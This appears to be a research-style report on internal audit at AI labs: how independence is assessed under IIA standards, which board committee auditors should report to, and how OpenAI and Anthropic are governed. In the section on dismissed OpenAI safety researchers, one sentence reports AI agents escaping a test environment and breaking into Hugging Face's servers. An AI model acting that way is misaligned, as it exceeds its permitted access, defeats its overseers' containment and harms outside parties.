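Under Standard 8.4, the chief audit executive plans the external assessment and discusses the plan with the board. The essential conditions for the board are to approve the plan, including the assessor's competence and independence, and to require the complete results directly from the assessor, so that the chief audit executive can't soften them first. At least one member of the assessment team must be a Certified Internal Auditor. Experience in the organisation's industry is a consideration rather than a requirement, so the team that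 assesses an AI lab's internal auditors may have no experience with AI.

A company can instead choose a self-assessment with independent validation, which is usually cheaper because its own auditors do most of the work. They grade themselves against the Standards and document the evidence, and an outsider checks that they did so completely and accurately. This seems a reasonable way to save money when checking whether auditors keep their files in order, but it is a poor way to check independence. Auditors who see themselves as the chief executive's protectors are unlikely to give themselves a lower grade for it, and the outsider starts from their assessment.

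### Who may review the auditors

Staff from another department, a parent company or a sister company don't count as independent assessors. Two organisations can't review each other, presumably because each would have a reason to be lenient. But three or more organisations in the same industry may form a cycle in which A reviews B, B reviews C and C reviews A. Three AI labs could do this and get assessors who understand their work. They would have to open confidential records to competitors, though, and all three would benefit from an easy standard.

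The IIA is less strict about former employees and consultants. It advises the chief audit executive to consider how long ago a former employee left, but sets no minimum. It lists auditing the company's accounts, helping its internal auditors and advising on governance or risk as potential impairments, but bans none. An accounting firm that sells a lab advice on risk management could probably also review the lab's internal audit, if the board were satisfied.

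### What an assessor can find out

Much of the evidence of independence is in documents. The assessor can read the charter, the auditors' budget requests, the board's approval of the chief audit executive's appointment, and minutes that record the yearly confirmation of independence or a discussion of threats to it. If the board has refused an essential condition, the assessor examines the reasons and judges whether the alternative makes up for the missing condition, according to the Institute of Internal Auditors' *What happens if an organization does not conform with the new Standards?* A full review also includes interviews, feedback surveys and a look at the auditors' working papers, according to IIA-Australia.

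Among these documents, a request for twelve auditors alongside a budget for seven is hard to explain away, but the minutes of a private session prove only that people met. An assessor would learn more by comparing draft findings with final reports, or by asking why an audit was dropped from the plan. Even these checks would miss problems that auditors never put in a draft because they have learned "what not to know".

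Interviews with junior auditors are probably the best source on pressure from their superiors. But an auditor who admits to dropping a finding under pressure is accusing the boss, and many auditors in the South African survey would speak up only anonymously. An assessor who interviews junior auditors with the chief audit executive in the room will therefore learn very little.

### How a function can pass with weak independence

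The IIA's rating criteria are in its *Quality Assessment Manual, 2024 Edition* (2024), which costs between $280 and $400, so few outsiders are likely to have read them. But IIA Netherlands' free scoring guide, *Scaling Guidelines, based on GIAS* (2024), uses the manual's four ratings, and Dutch assessors have to use it.

A function fully conforms with a standard if it has no gaps. It generally conforms if it has gaps but still achieves the standard's purpose. If it doesn't achieve that purpose, it partially conforms when the necessary corrections are fairly small and does not conform when they are large. Assessors combine these ratings into one for each of the 15 principles, and then into an overall rating.

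Dutch assessors score the essential conditions alongside the "musts", so a board that neglects its part can lower its auditors' rating. This gives organisations some practical reason to treat the conditions as mandatory, as BDO says they should. But the guide marks only some items as critical. For Standard 7.1, on independence, these include a direct reporting line to the board and the chief audit executive's yearly confirmation. The board's say over the chief audit executive's removal and its private meetings with them are not marked as critical, so a function that falls partly short on both can still generally conform with the standard.

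The overall rating is even more lenient. A function can "generally achieve" the Standards while only partly achieving one of the first twelve principles, which include Principle 7, on independence. Assessors may depart from this formula if they explain why. Similarly, the IIA's *How does the IIA determine if the internal audit function passes* confirms that falling short on a single standard need not change the overall result. A company could therefore truthfully announce that its internal audit had passed even though the assessor had found it insufficiently independent.

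The guide is much stricter about how auditors are treated inside their own department. If they don't feel supported in reporting well-evidenced results, the function does not conform with Standard 1.1, on honesty and courage, and so fails overall under the formula. An honest answer in an interview can therefore lower the rating more than a year without private meetings. That seems the right priority, but it gives the chief audit executive a strong interest in what the staff say.

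### Most functions pass

A function that fails an outside assessment may not state that its work conforms with the Standards, and must disclose the nonconformance to the appropriate stakeholders. The regulations of IIA Netherlands (2024) also require a function that conforms only partially, or not at all, to correct the problems and pass a reassessment within 12 months. The institute can end the chief audit executive's membership or start disciplinary proceedings. It has no such power over directors, so the person at risk may be a chief audit executive whose board refused to meet with them.

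Few functions fall short in external assessments. Hartog (2021), in *Lessons Learned from External Quality Assessments 2019-2020*, analysed reviews of 44 Dutch functions under the previous Standards. Of the 44, 41 generally conformed and three partially conformed. In 2018, when assessors could only pass or fail a function, three of 35 had failed. Small teams did about as well as large ones.

Assessors concluded that all 44 functions were positioned in a way that guaranteed their independence. They were willing to criticize, and found that ten functions only partially conformed in how they planned their audits, and 13 in how they covered governance, risk management and control. Dutch internal auditors may really have been well positioned, but it is also far easier for a company to set up a correct formal reporting line than to plan a good audit. A function's formal position may not reveal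 orders to suppress findings like those that chief audit executives described in the 2015 global survey.

A result that every internal audit function achieves can't help a board or an investor tell a strong function from a weak one, and neither can the formal reporting line.

The 93% pass rate may also be slightly too high, because it excludes functions that had not yet been reviewed. In IIA Netherlands' *TKT terugblik 2023 en plan 2024*, the Dutch body that supervises the reviews reported that 46 were due in 2022 and that it had completed 33 of them by the end of October 2023. It complained that a fair number of members paid too little attention to deadlines. If weak functions are more likely to postpone their reviews, the true pass rate is lower.

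Pass rates don't show whether audit functions that pass find more problems than those that fail. To test this, researchers would have to compare ratings with the frauds and other failures discovered later, and companies would have to release their bad ratings as well as their good ones. A good rating could mislead in a case like Wells Fargo's, where the OCC faulted the chief auditor for failing to plan the right audits. Assessors sample files only from audits that took place. They also look at how the auditors chose their subjects, but they would need to know the bank well to notice that a subject was missing.

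### Choosing and preparing for the assessor

The most obvious objection to these reviews is that the people under review organise them. In the Netherlands, the internal audit function chooses its assessor from an approved list and pays for the review. An assessor who wants to be hired again, or to sell the company something else, has a reason to be lenient. The IIA and its affiliates also sell reviews. These reviews are IIA-Australia's "primary offering", and the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Quality Services Frequently Asked Questions* mentions readiness assessments for functions preparing for the new Standards.

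A function can also pay an outsider for a pre-assessment, which identifies what it needs to fix before the real review. IIA-Australia says that chief audit executives who do this are more likely to get a higher rating, though it supports this with testimonials rather than figures. The improvements may well be real, and a function that has started holding private sessions is better than one that hasn't. But the pre-assessment report generally doesn't go to the audit committee, so if it describes an executive who has been interfering with audits, the committee may never find out. A committee can avoid this by asking for the reports from both the pre-assessment and the review.

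The five-year interval between assessments also leaves a gap. The Dutch guide tells assessors to judge the current situation and to select files from at most the past 18 months, because the purpose is to learn and improve. The file review therefore misses at least three and a half years of every five. If a finance chief cut the auditors' budget by 30% after an embarrassing finding in 2027, an assessor who arrived in 2030 might not look at the cut. The IIA suggests an earlier review when the chief executive or chief audit executive changes, and a board could also ask for one after a large budget cut.

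The Dutch institute has addressed some of these objections. Its supervisory body vets the people who lead the reviews, can demand their files and receives every full report, whatever the result. Members of the body are barred from working for firms that carry out reviews. It also publishes the names of organisations that pass, but an organisation may be missing from the list because its audit function failed, postponed its review or wasn't due for one. The body's members are still internal auditors appointed by the institute's board. A bank supervisor that inspects internal audit is more independent, since it sells the bank nothing and can order it to fix problems.

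### What an AI lab's rating would tell outsiders

Suppose an AI lab announces in 2028 that an independent assessor found its internal audit to "generally achieve" the IIA's Standards. Outsiders could infer that the lab has an audit charter and a working audit process, and probably that its auditors have a direct line to the board. They couldn't infer that the auditors had examined any safety tests, because the charter may leave out the research division. They also couldn't tell whether Principle 7 was the one the function had only partly achieved.

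They would learn more from the IIA's Quality Certification, which is available only to functions that fully conform with all 52 standards and did not use a self-assessment. But if a function's charter is narrow, full conformance would be little evidence of safety.

A lab that wanted outsiders to rely on its rating could publish a page of detail with it without making its models easier to steal. The page would list the rating for Principle 7, any essential condition the board had refused, the areas outside the charter, the dates of the files reviewed, and any other work the lab pays the assessor to do.

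### Stricter conditions for auditing AI developers

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a different kind of outside check, in which auditors with access to confidential records and staff would examine an AI developer's safety and security practices and test the company's claims about them. They consider internal audit not independent enough to provide credible assurance on its own. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so have an interest in demand for outside audits. But the paper's conditions for independence come largely from financial auditing and are stricter than those the IIA sets for reviewers of internal audit.

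| Matter | IIA's Standard 8.4 | IIA Netherlands | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice and payment | Chief audit executive plans the review; board approves the assessor | Function chooses from an approved list and pays | Move away from payment by the audited company |
| Other services to the company | Potential impairment to consider | Safeguards and disclosure if recent | Strict separation from auditing |
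| Former employees | Consider how long ago they left | No specific rule | Cooling-off periods; recent employees limited to narrow technical work |
| Dependence on one client | No specific rule | No specific rule | No material share of revenue from any client |
| Frequency | At least every five years | Every five years, or sooner after a poor result | Governance once or twice a year, plus reviews after major changes |
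| Publication | Complete results go to the board | Names of organisations that pass | Public summary or redacted report |
| Oversight of assessors | No specific rule | Supervisory body within the institute | Independent oversight body |

The limit on revenue from one client may be the hardest condition to meet. In other fields the threshold is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm that audited only five AI labs would have to earn at least 20% of its fees from one of them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that audit firms could take on other clients. They would bar only lead auditors from holding shares in the company under audit, and have everyone else disclose theirs, because experts without shares in AI companies are scarce.

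These auditors could also test internal audit in a way that a quality assessor might not. If they found that a lab had released a model before finishing its safety tests, they could check whether the internal auditors had noticed and whether the board had heard about it. A few such checks would be better evidence of whether the internal auditors were independent than the minutes would.

A lab can improve its quality assessments without waiting for this new profession. Firms that review internal audit can find clients in every industry, so they don't need to depend on a handful of labs. The audit committee could choose the assessor itself, bar the firm from selling the lab anything else in the two years before and after the review, and repeat the review every year while the lab is growing quickly.

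## Should a lab's internal auditors report to the audit committee or the safety committee?

The "board" in the IIA Standards is usually an audit committee, but some AI labs also have a safety committee, which oversees the safety and security of their models and is more likely to understand a finding about a model. Such a lab has to decide which committee approves the auditors' plan, which protects the chief audit executive's job, and which is told first when something goes wrong. It can divide these roles between the two committees.

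### What the listing rules guarantee

In the US, an audit committee gets much of its authority from the rules for companies with listed shares. Under the SEC's Rule 10A-3, every committee member must be an independent director, who may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company or be affiliated with it. The committee appoints, pays and oversees the external auditor. It can hire its own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense.

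No listing rule sets such conditions for safety committees. Suppose a computer science professor sits on a listed lab's board and earns $100,000 a year advising its researchers. The professor can't join the audit committee but could chair the safety committee, and may well be the director who understands the models best.

Rule 10A-3 doesn't specify who oversees internal auditors, but the New York Stock Exchange's Rule 303A.07 requires listed companies to have an internal audit function that gives management and the audit committee ongoing assessments of risk management and internal controls. The committee must also meet separately with the internal auditors from time to time. A newly listed company has a year to set up the function. A lab listed on the NYSE could therefore have its internal auditors report to its safety committee as well as its audit committee, but not instead of it. Nasdaq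 has no equivalent rule, so a lab listed there has more freedom, as does a lab with no listed shares.

Stock exchanges require audit committee members to have financial skills. The New York Stock Exchange requires all members to be financially literate and at least one to have expertise in accounting or financial management, but it doesn't require any of them to know how a language model works. Rule 10A-3 requires a complaints procedure for accounting and auditing matters, so the procedure might not cover an engineer's concern about a skipped safety test.

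### What Schuett and Gomez propose

Schuett proposes that internal auditors at AI developers report to the board, typically its audit committee. He reasons that outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and that a chief audit executive can tell them how far to trust the chief risk officer's estimate of a risk. This argument applies to whichever committee relies on the estimate, which for risks from models would be the safety committee, if there is one. Schuett doesn't compare the two committees, perhaps because the leading developers didn't seem to have a board risk committee, or an internal audit function, when he was writing.

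*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out the practical options in more detail and divides possible audits into three levels.

| Level | What the auditors examine | How fast the findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests for dangerous abilities, and safeguards that block harmful answers | Fast | High |
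| System | Access controls, monitoring, incident response and protection against theft of the model | At a medium pace | Medium |
| Governance | Board oversight, safety committees, release approvals and overrides | Slowly | Low |

An audit committee can probably handle governance audits and many system audits, because these use methods that companies have long applied to ordinary IT. It would struggle to assess a report that a test underestimates what a model can do. A lab still needs both the cheaper governance audits and the harder model audits, because each can miss what the other finds. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and incident policies but left known software flaws unrepaired until hackers used them in 2017.

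Governance audits also cover the safety committee's work. If the auditors report only to that committee, they have to report its failings to the committee itself. They face the same problem when they audit a chief executive who is also their administrative superior. An audit committee has less of a stake in how well the safety committee reviews releases.

Timing is a reason for auditors to report to whichever committee meets more often. Annual audits of high-risk areas are the professional norm, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a lab could release three between audits. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest adding unscheduled reviews, for example when a lab has released a model without a required safety sign-off. Such a review takes six to eight weeks, or 40% to 50% of the time between releases. It gives only limited assurance,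 and auditors who do too many will neglect their planned work.

Gomez and colleagues favour keeping a chief audit executive in-house and bringing in outside specialists. The chief audit executive can then keep the most sensitive records inside the lab and show the specialists only what they need. If even the auditors can't see technical records such as logs and test results, they can judge whether a control seems well designed but often not whether it worked. They should tell the board that their assurance is limited. A safety committee is more likely than an audit committee to recognise how much this limit matters.

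### The EU Code names internal audit but doesn't choose a committee

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes close to requiring internal audit at the leading AI developers. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the relevant one here.

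Commitment 8 of that chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers responsibility for "systemic risks", the risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. It divides this responsibility into overseeing the risks, managing them, monitoring how the company manages them, and providing assurance that its processes are adequate. The terminology differs, but the division is close to the IIA's Three Lines Model with a board above it.

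The assurance goes to "the management body in its supervisory function or another suitable independent body". In a US company, the first of these is roughly the board of directors. Internal audit is listed as one possible provider of the assurance, "if available". One condition for the EU to presume that a company has met this part of the commitment is that it has made somebody responsible for assurance, such as a chief audit executive, with support from an internal audit function "or equivalent". A lab can therefore comply without internal audit, but having it is probably the easiest way to show compliance.

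The Code doesn't specify which committee the auditors should report to. It gives "a risk committee or audit committee" as examples of who might oversee systemic risk, but doesn't require the overseeing committee to receive the assurance. A lab could put its safety committee in charge of oversight and send the auditors' reports to the audit committee, and Commitment 8 wouldn't require the two committees to communicate. The Code also doesn't set rules on who appoints, pays or dismisses the chief audit executive. Gomez and colleagues likewise conclude that it leaves the structure of the assurance function to the company.

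The company's management bodies must oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to everyone with a responsibility under Commitment 8. Without their own allocation of computing power, auditors who want to rerun a test may have to ask the head of research for it.

Signatories to the Code of Practice must describe in their safety framework how they have divided these responsibilities, and must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models were due to begin on 2 August 2026. If nobody has to send audit findings to the safety committee, an official reading the framework could at least ask why.

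US state law is vaguer. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework that covers their internal governance practices. They must also give certain safety staff an anonymous way to report concerns, and update directors on those concerns every quarter. New York's RAISE Act takes a broadly similar approach to safety frameworks. Neither law appears to require an internal audit function or specify which committee it should report to.

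### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

A safety committee can have more power over releases than an audit committee normally does. OpenAI's safety committee originally included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and could only make recommendations. Fortune (2024) reported that in September 2024 OpenAI removed Altman from the committee and gave it the authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches until it was satisfied. Its chair is Zico Kolter, who at the time headed the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members then were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone and lawyer Nicole Seligman.

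The committee still had four members and the power to halt releases in November 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, who from 2017 to 2021 led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He also advises a US government centre that evaluates AI models, where he recuses himself from anything to do with OpenAI. His career illustrates the common difficulty that someone who can judge a safety test has probably worked for a lab, a regulator or an outside evaluator, and may have ties to them.

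OpenAI's safety committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, but oversees safety across both organisations. In November 2025 Kolter, the committee's chair, was due to sit on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, although he could attend the company's board meetings and see the information it received about safety decisions. Christiano, the committee's newest member, is a non-voting observer on the company's board. Neither can therefore vote there on an auditor's budget, even though the committee can stop the company from releasing a model. If the company's own audit committee oversees the auditors, a finding sent to both committees has to go to committees of two different boards.

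In 2024 OpenAI said that its safety committee would receive regular reports on technical assessments and post-release monitoring, and would talk regularly to the safety and security teams. Much of this information comes from people whose work the committee is supposed to judge. Internal auditors could check it, for example by comparing a report that a test was complete with the test's logs.

### What board control over removal would have covered

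On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident, disclosed in July, in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate.

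OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation found the three safety researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI described a pattern of violations to Forlini (2026) but didn't give specifics (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

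The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him, but did not put in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He replies, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang says the company's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and that she had asked IT to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the researchers also fear the company will retreat from a recent safety commitment, and that OpenAI denies it will.

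Outsiders can't tell who is right. Both sides could be partly right, since a company may punish a real violation more harshly when the employee's work has been awkward for it.

Giving a board committee control over the removal of OpenAI's chief audit executive wouldn't have protected these three, because they worked in safety. Even a junior auditor would have had no right to a board decision. If Korbak had been the chief audit executive, the directors would have had to approve his removal. They might still have dismissed him, but they could have reviewed the alleged violations and heard his side before a security guard took his badge, as he says happened.

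Korbak, Wang and Balesni did appeal to the committee that oversees safety, but only after they had lost their jobs. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other OpenAI bodies, they warn that if conduct that was normal a month ago is now grounds for dismissal, employees are "left guessing where the line is". Without deciding whether the dismissals were fair, auditors could check whether OpenAI had written rules about what staff could tell METR, whether the staff had seen them, and whether colleagues who did the same things had kept their jobs.

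Auditors could also help before a dismissal. Schuett suggests that employees take safety concerns to internal audit, which can pass them to the board without letting sensitive information out of the company. This would be credible only if staff trusted the chief audit executive more than their own managers.

The EU Code offers little protection in a case like this. It lists the absence of retaliation as one example of a healthy risk culture, but this seems mainly to cover people who give information to the authorities, and METR is a nonprofit, not a public authority.

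A lab's board could extend some protection to safety staff by having a committee review dismissals from certain roles. A full veto would probably go too far, because a company has to be able to act the same day if an employee is leaking secrets. The company could instead suspend the person's access immediately, keep them on full pay, and show the committee its evidence within two weeks, before making the dismissal final. The safety committee would be better able than the audit committee to judge whether contact with an outside evaluator was a normal part of the job.

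### A skipped test under four reporting lines

Suppose a lab's safety framework requires staff to test whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon. On 3 May 2027 the auditors discover that staff skipped the test for a model released in March and reused the previous model's result. The paper the safety committee received before the release listed the test as complete. The head of research says the two models are so similar that a new test would have made no difference.

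The lab plans to release its next model on 21 June. The safety committee can delay releases and meets before then, on 17 May. The audit committee cannot delay releases and does not meet until 28 June.

If the chief audit executive reports to the audit committee, they can phone its chair on 3 May. The chair will probably ask who listed the test as complete, whether other entries were wrong, and whether the lab has told customers or regulators that it ran every test. Those are the right questions about the record, but the chair may not know whether to believe the head of research, and can't stop the June release of another model without going to the safety committee or the full board. If the chair leaves the matter for the next meeting, the audit committee will discuss it a week after that release.

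If the auditors report to the safety committee, its members hear about the skipped test by 17 May at the latest. They are more likely than the audit committee to know whether similar models can differ in a dangerous ability, and they can order the test and hold the June release until they see the result. However, they approved the March release based on a false paper, so a thorough investigation might embarrass them. If the March model then passes the test, they may be tempted to treat the false entry as a clerical error.

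Under the Chartered IIA's code, internal auditors shouldn't second-guess the decisions of the board's committees, but they should examine the information those committees receive. The lab's auditors can therefore report that the paper was wrong without arguing that the safety committee should have refused the release. That makes the finding easier for the committee to accept, unless the auditors also discover that someone had warned the committee about the paper.

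With a joint reporting line, both committees hear on 3 May, and between them they understand the model and the record. If the lab also requires both to agree before it removes the chief audit executive, neither committee can punish the auditor on its own. But each committee may assume that the other is dealing with the problem. They may also disagree about the auditors' budget, which gives an executive who wants to cut it an ally on the more sympathetic committee. A director who sits on both committees could prevent some of this, but the arrangement would then depend heavily on that person.

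**A lab's internal auditors could report primarily to the audit committee and send copies of their reports to the safety committee.** The Chartered IIA's code sets out a similar arrangement for board risk committees. The audit committee and its chair control the chief audit executive's job and the budget, but the auditors also report to the risk committee and present to it as appropriate. At least once a year, the auditors give both committees their overall opinion on how well the organisation governs and controls its risks.

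A lab shouldn't copy this part of the code word for word. The risk committee receives "consolidated" reports, which summarise internal audit's results. If a lab did the same, its safety committee might first read about the skipped test in a quarterly summary, after the June release. The auditors need to send the individual finding to both the safety committee and the audit committee on the same day.

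Under the code, auditors' reports also include an independent view of management's plans for fixing a problem, which might involve restricting business until the fix is in place. This provision is worth copying unchanged. If the head of research proposed running the missing test in July, the auditors could tell both committees that the June release would still depend on the faulty approval process.

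| Reporting line | Speed | Expertise | Risk that the finding falls between the committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit committee | Slow, unless the chair acts between meetings | Good on records, weak on models | High, because only the safety committee can delay a release |
| Safety committee | Fast | Good on models, weaker on records | Moderate, because nobody may pursue the false entry |
| Joint | Fast to hear, slower to decide | Good on both | High, unless each committee has its own task |
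| Audit committee, with copies to the safety committee | Fast if the auditors copy individual findings at once | Good on both | Low if the safety committee has to respond, otherwise moderate |

In most labs with two independent committees, internal auditors should probably report primarily to the audit committee and copy the safety committee on safety findings the same day. This keeps the safety committee from controlling the auditors who examine its work, and a lab listed in New York has to involve the audit committee anyway. The experiments on reporting lines don't help much with this choice because they compared audit committees with management, not with safety committees.

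The lab should also write down what each committee does with a safety finding. In this example, the safety committee could have five working days to decide whether to restrict the March model or delay the June one, and would have to give its reasons in writing. The audit committee would investigate the false entry and keep the finding open until the lab had corrected its approval process. If the safety committee missed its deadline, the chief audit executive would take the finding to the full board.

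A lab should reverse the arrangement if its audit committee consists of the founder's business partners and its safety committee consists of independent directors. The safety committee should then control the chief audit executive's appointment, pay and removal. The audit committee would still receive every finding about the accounts, and someone other than the safety committee would have to commission any audit of the safety committee's work.

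## Who counts as the board when a nonprofit, a trust or founders hold control?

An audit committee's control over the chief audit executive's job is weaker if somebody else can replace the committee's members. At most listed companies, only the shareholders can do that, and they rarely act together. At OpenAI, a nonprofit can. At Anthropic, a trust can replace most of the directors, and the founders control the election of the rest. The IIA wants the chief audit executive to report to "the board", but at these labs more than one body could count as the board.

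### The IIA's definition leaves the choice open

For organisations with several governing bodies, the IIA defines the board as "the body or bodies authorized to provide the internal audit function" with its authority, role and responsibilities. This is circular for a lab that is still deciding which body to authorize, because whichever one it chooses becomes the board. The lab could have the internal audit charter approved by the company's directors or by the directors of a nonprofit that controls the company.

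The previous definition of "board" gave a chief audit executive slightly more support in an argument about which body qualifies. According to the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Glossary Comparison* (2024), it described a body that directs or oversees the organisation and holds senior management accountable, and that typically includes people from outside management. The 2024 definition drops both points.

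Where an organisation has several boards or tiers, the chief audit executive should document the structure and explain how it fits the definition of a board. Standard 7.1 requires this record if the structure doesn't support independence, but doesn't specify who must receive it. At a lab whose founders both control and run it, the chief audit executive would be an employee writing that the founders have too much power over audits, and the founders might be the first to read the record.

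The IIA's advice for public bodies is more helpful because many of them, like these labs, have several layers of governance. A governing body that can't appoint or remove the chief audit executive should still give its opinion on those decisions. Chief audit executives should check with the board and senior managers before acting on an elected official's instructions, unless that official oversees internal audit directly. If an AI lab followed this advice, a trustee who wanted an audit of the lab's security would take the request to the audit committee. The committee would also ask for the trustees' opinion before removing the chief audit executive.

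### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, became publicly traded on 19 November 2026 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed in October, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for "the long-term benefit of humanity". The directors must also consider the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct.

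Anthropic divides control among five classes of shares. Only Class A and Class N carry a financial stake.

| Holder | Shares | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | One Class T share | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| A company owned by the seven co-founders | One Class F share | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors |
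| The public, and the founders personally | Class A | The remaining 49.9% |
| Employees other than the founders | Class E | Limited matters only |
| Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Class N | None, unless the law requires it |

The founders need a majority among themselves to decide how their Class F share votes. Without one, the share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The founders' share disappears once their group has had fewer than three members for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

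Anthropic's founders include its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who is also a director, and its president, Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board. A chief audit executive who took a complaint about management to the chair would therefore be taking it to a member of management.

Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" on Nasdaq because one group holds more than half of the votes. Such companies may skip some of the exchange's rules on independent directors, but Nasdaq still requires them to have an independent audit committee, though not internal audit. The cover of the prospectus describes the share classes at length but mentions neither the audit committee nor internal audit, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic has a chief audit executive or who could dismiss them.

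### What the trust can do, and who can overrule it

Anthropic says it designed the trust to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company, so that they can balance the public's interests with the shareholders' (Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*). The trust is legally a "purpose trust", meaning that trustees manage it for a purpose rather than for the benefit of particular people (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). In late October 2026, the trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist, and one of the five seats was vacant.

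The trustees influence the company mainly through the directors they choose. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus denies them any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. But they receive some information directly. Before the listing, Anthropic had to notify them in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. *The Filing*, a blog post, adds that the trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, approve the reviewers and receive regular safety briefings.

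None of this gives the trustees a right to hear from the internal auditors. If the company prepares the briefings, the trustees, like any part-time director, depend on executives to tell them how well the executives are doing. An outside review would help, but the trustees have to know something is wrong before they can ask for one.

It is hard to tell how secure the trust's own powers are. In early October, loops found nothing in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation that would let other shareholders override the trust, and inferred that any way of dismantling it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. After the prospectus came out, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, presumably through the employees' Class E votes. Stokel-Walker also reports that changing the structure takes substantial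 agreement among several parties. This protects the trust from a chief executive acting alone, but less so if the trustees want to do something that founders and staff both oppose, such as keeping a profitable model off the market.

Supporters see the structure as a serious attempt to protect the mission from the stock market. The prospectus calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a Reuters story in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). Kevin Frazier, director of a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the structure was among the most interesting experiments in corporate governance, but also "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character. He pointed out that the founders helped select the first trustees, which could preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

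Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that other critics complain that the trust and the founders' votes together leave public shareholders little say. Kahn also reports that one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Trustees who may later take executive jobs raise the same concern as auditors who hope to become managers, though nothing suggests that Cuéllar went easy on the company. A ban on such moves for two or three years would deal with this concern.

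Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. That criticism is fair if the trustees are supposed to judge whether a model is dangerous, but it matters less for protecting internal audit. A former central banker should easily recognise when an executive is denying the auditors the money they need.

### OpenAI's nonprofit and the states' conditions

OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has more direct power than Anthropic's trustees. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, and the Foundation kept a 26% stake and the authority to appoint and remove all of the company's directors, Stokel-Walker reports. The Foundation can also halt a release through its safety committee. If Anthropic's trustees disagree with the directors they elected, they can only advise or replace them.

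OpenAI could restructure only if the attorneys general of Delaware and California did not object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records that the nonprofit retains control of the company. The two states obtained 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring. The group considers the most important to be that the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission in decisions about safety and security. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally also have to weigh shareholders' financial interests.

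The Foundation and the company share many directors, which weakens the Foundation as a check. Delaware therefore required that at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the safety committee's chair, be off the company's board within a year (Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025)). OpenAI seems to have met this condition in September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, as a director of the Foundation only. OpenAI must also give the state advance notice of significant governance changes.

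Senator Chris Coons of Delaware welcomed the agreement because it keeps a nonprofit in control while leaving OpenAI free to compete (Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025)). Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the protections were stronger than in earlier proposals. But she warned that directors who sit on both boards will find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits", and that OpenAI doesn't have to publish enough for outsiders to judge its governance.

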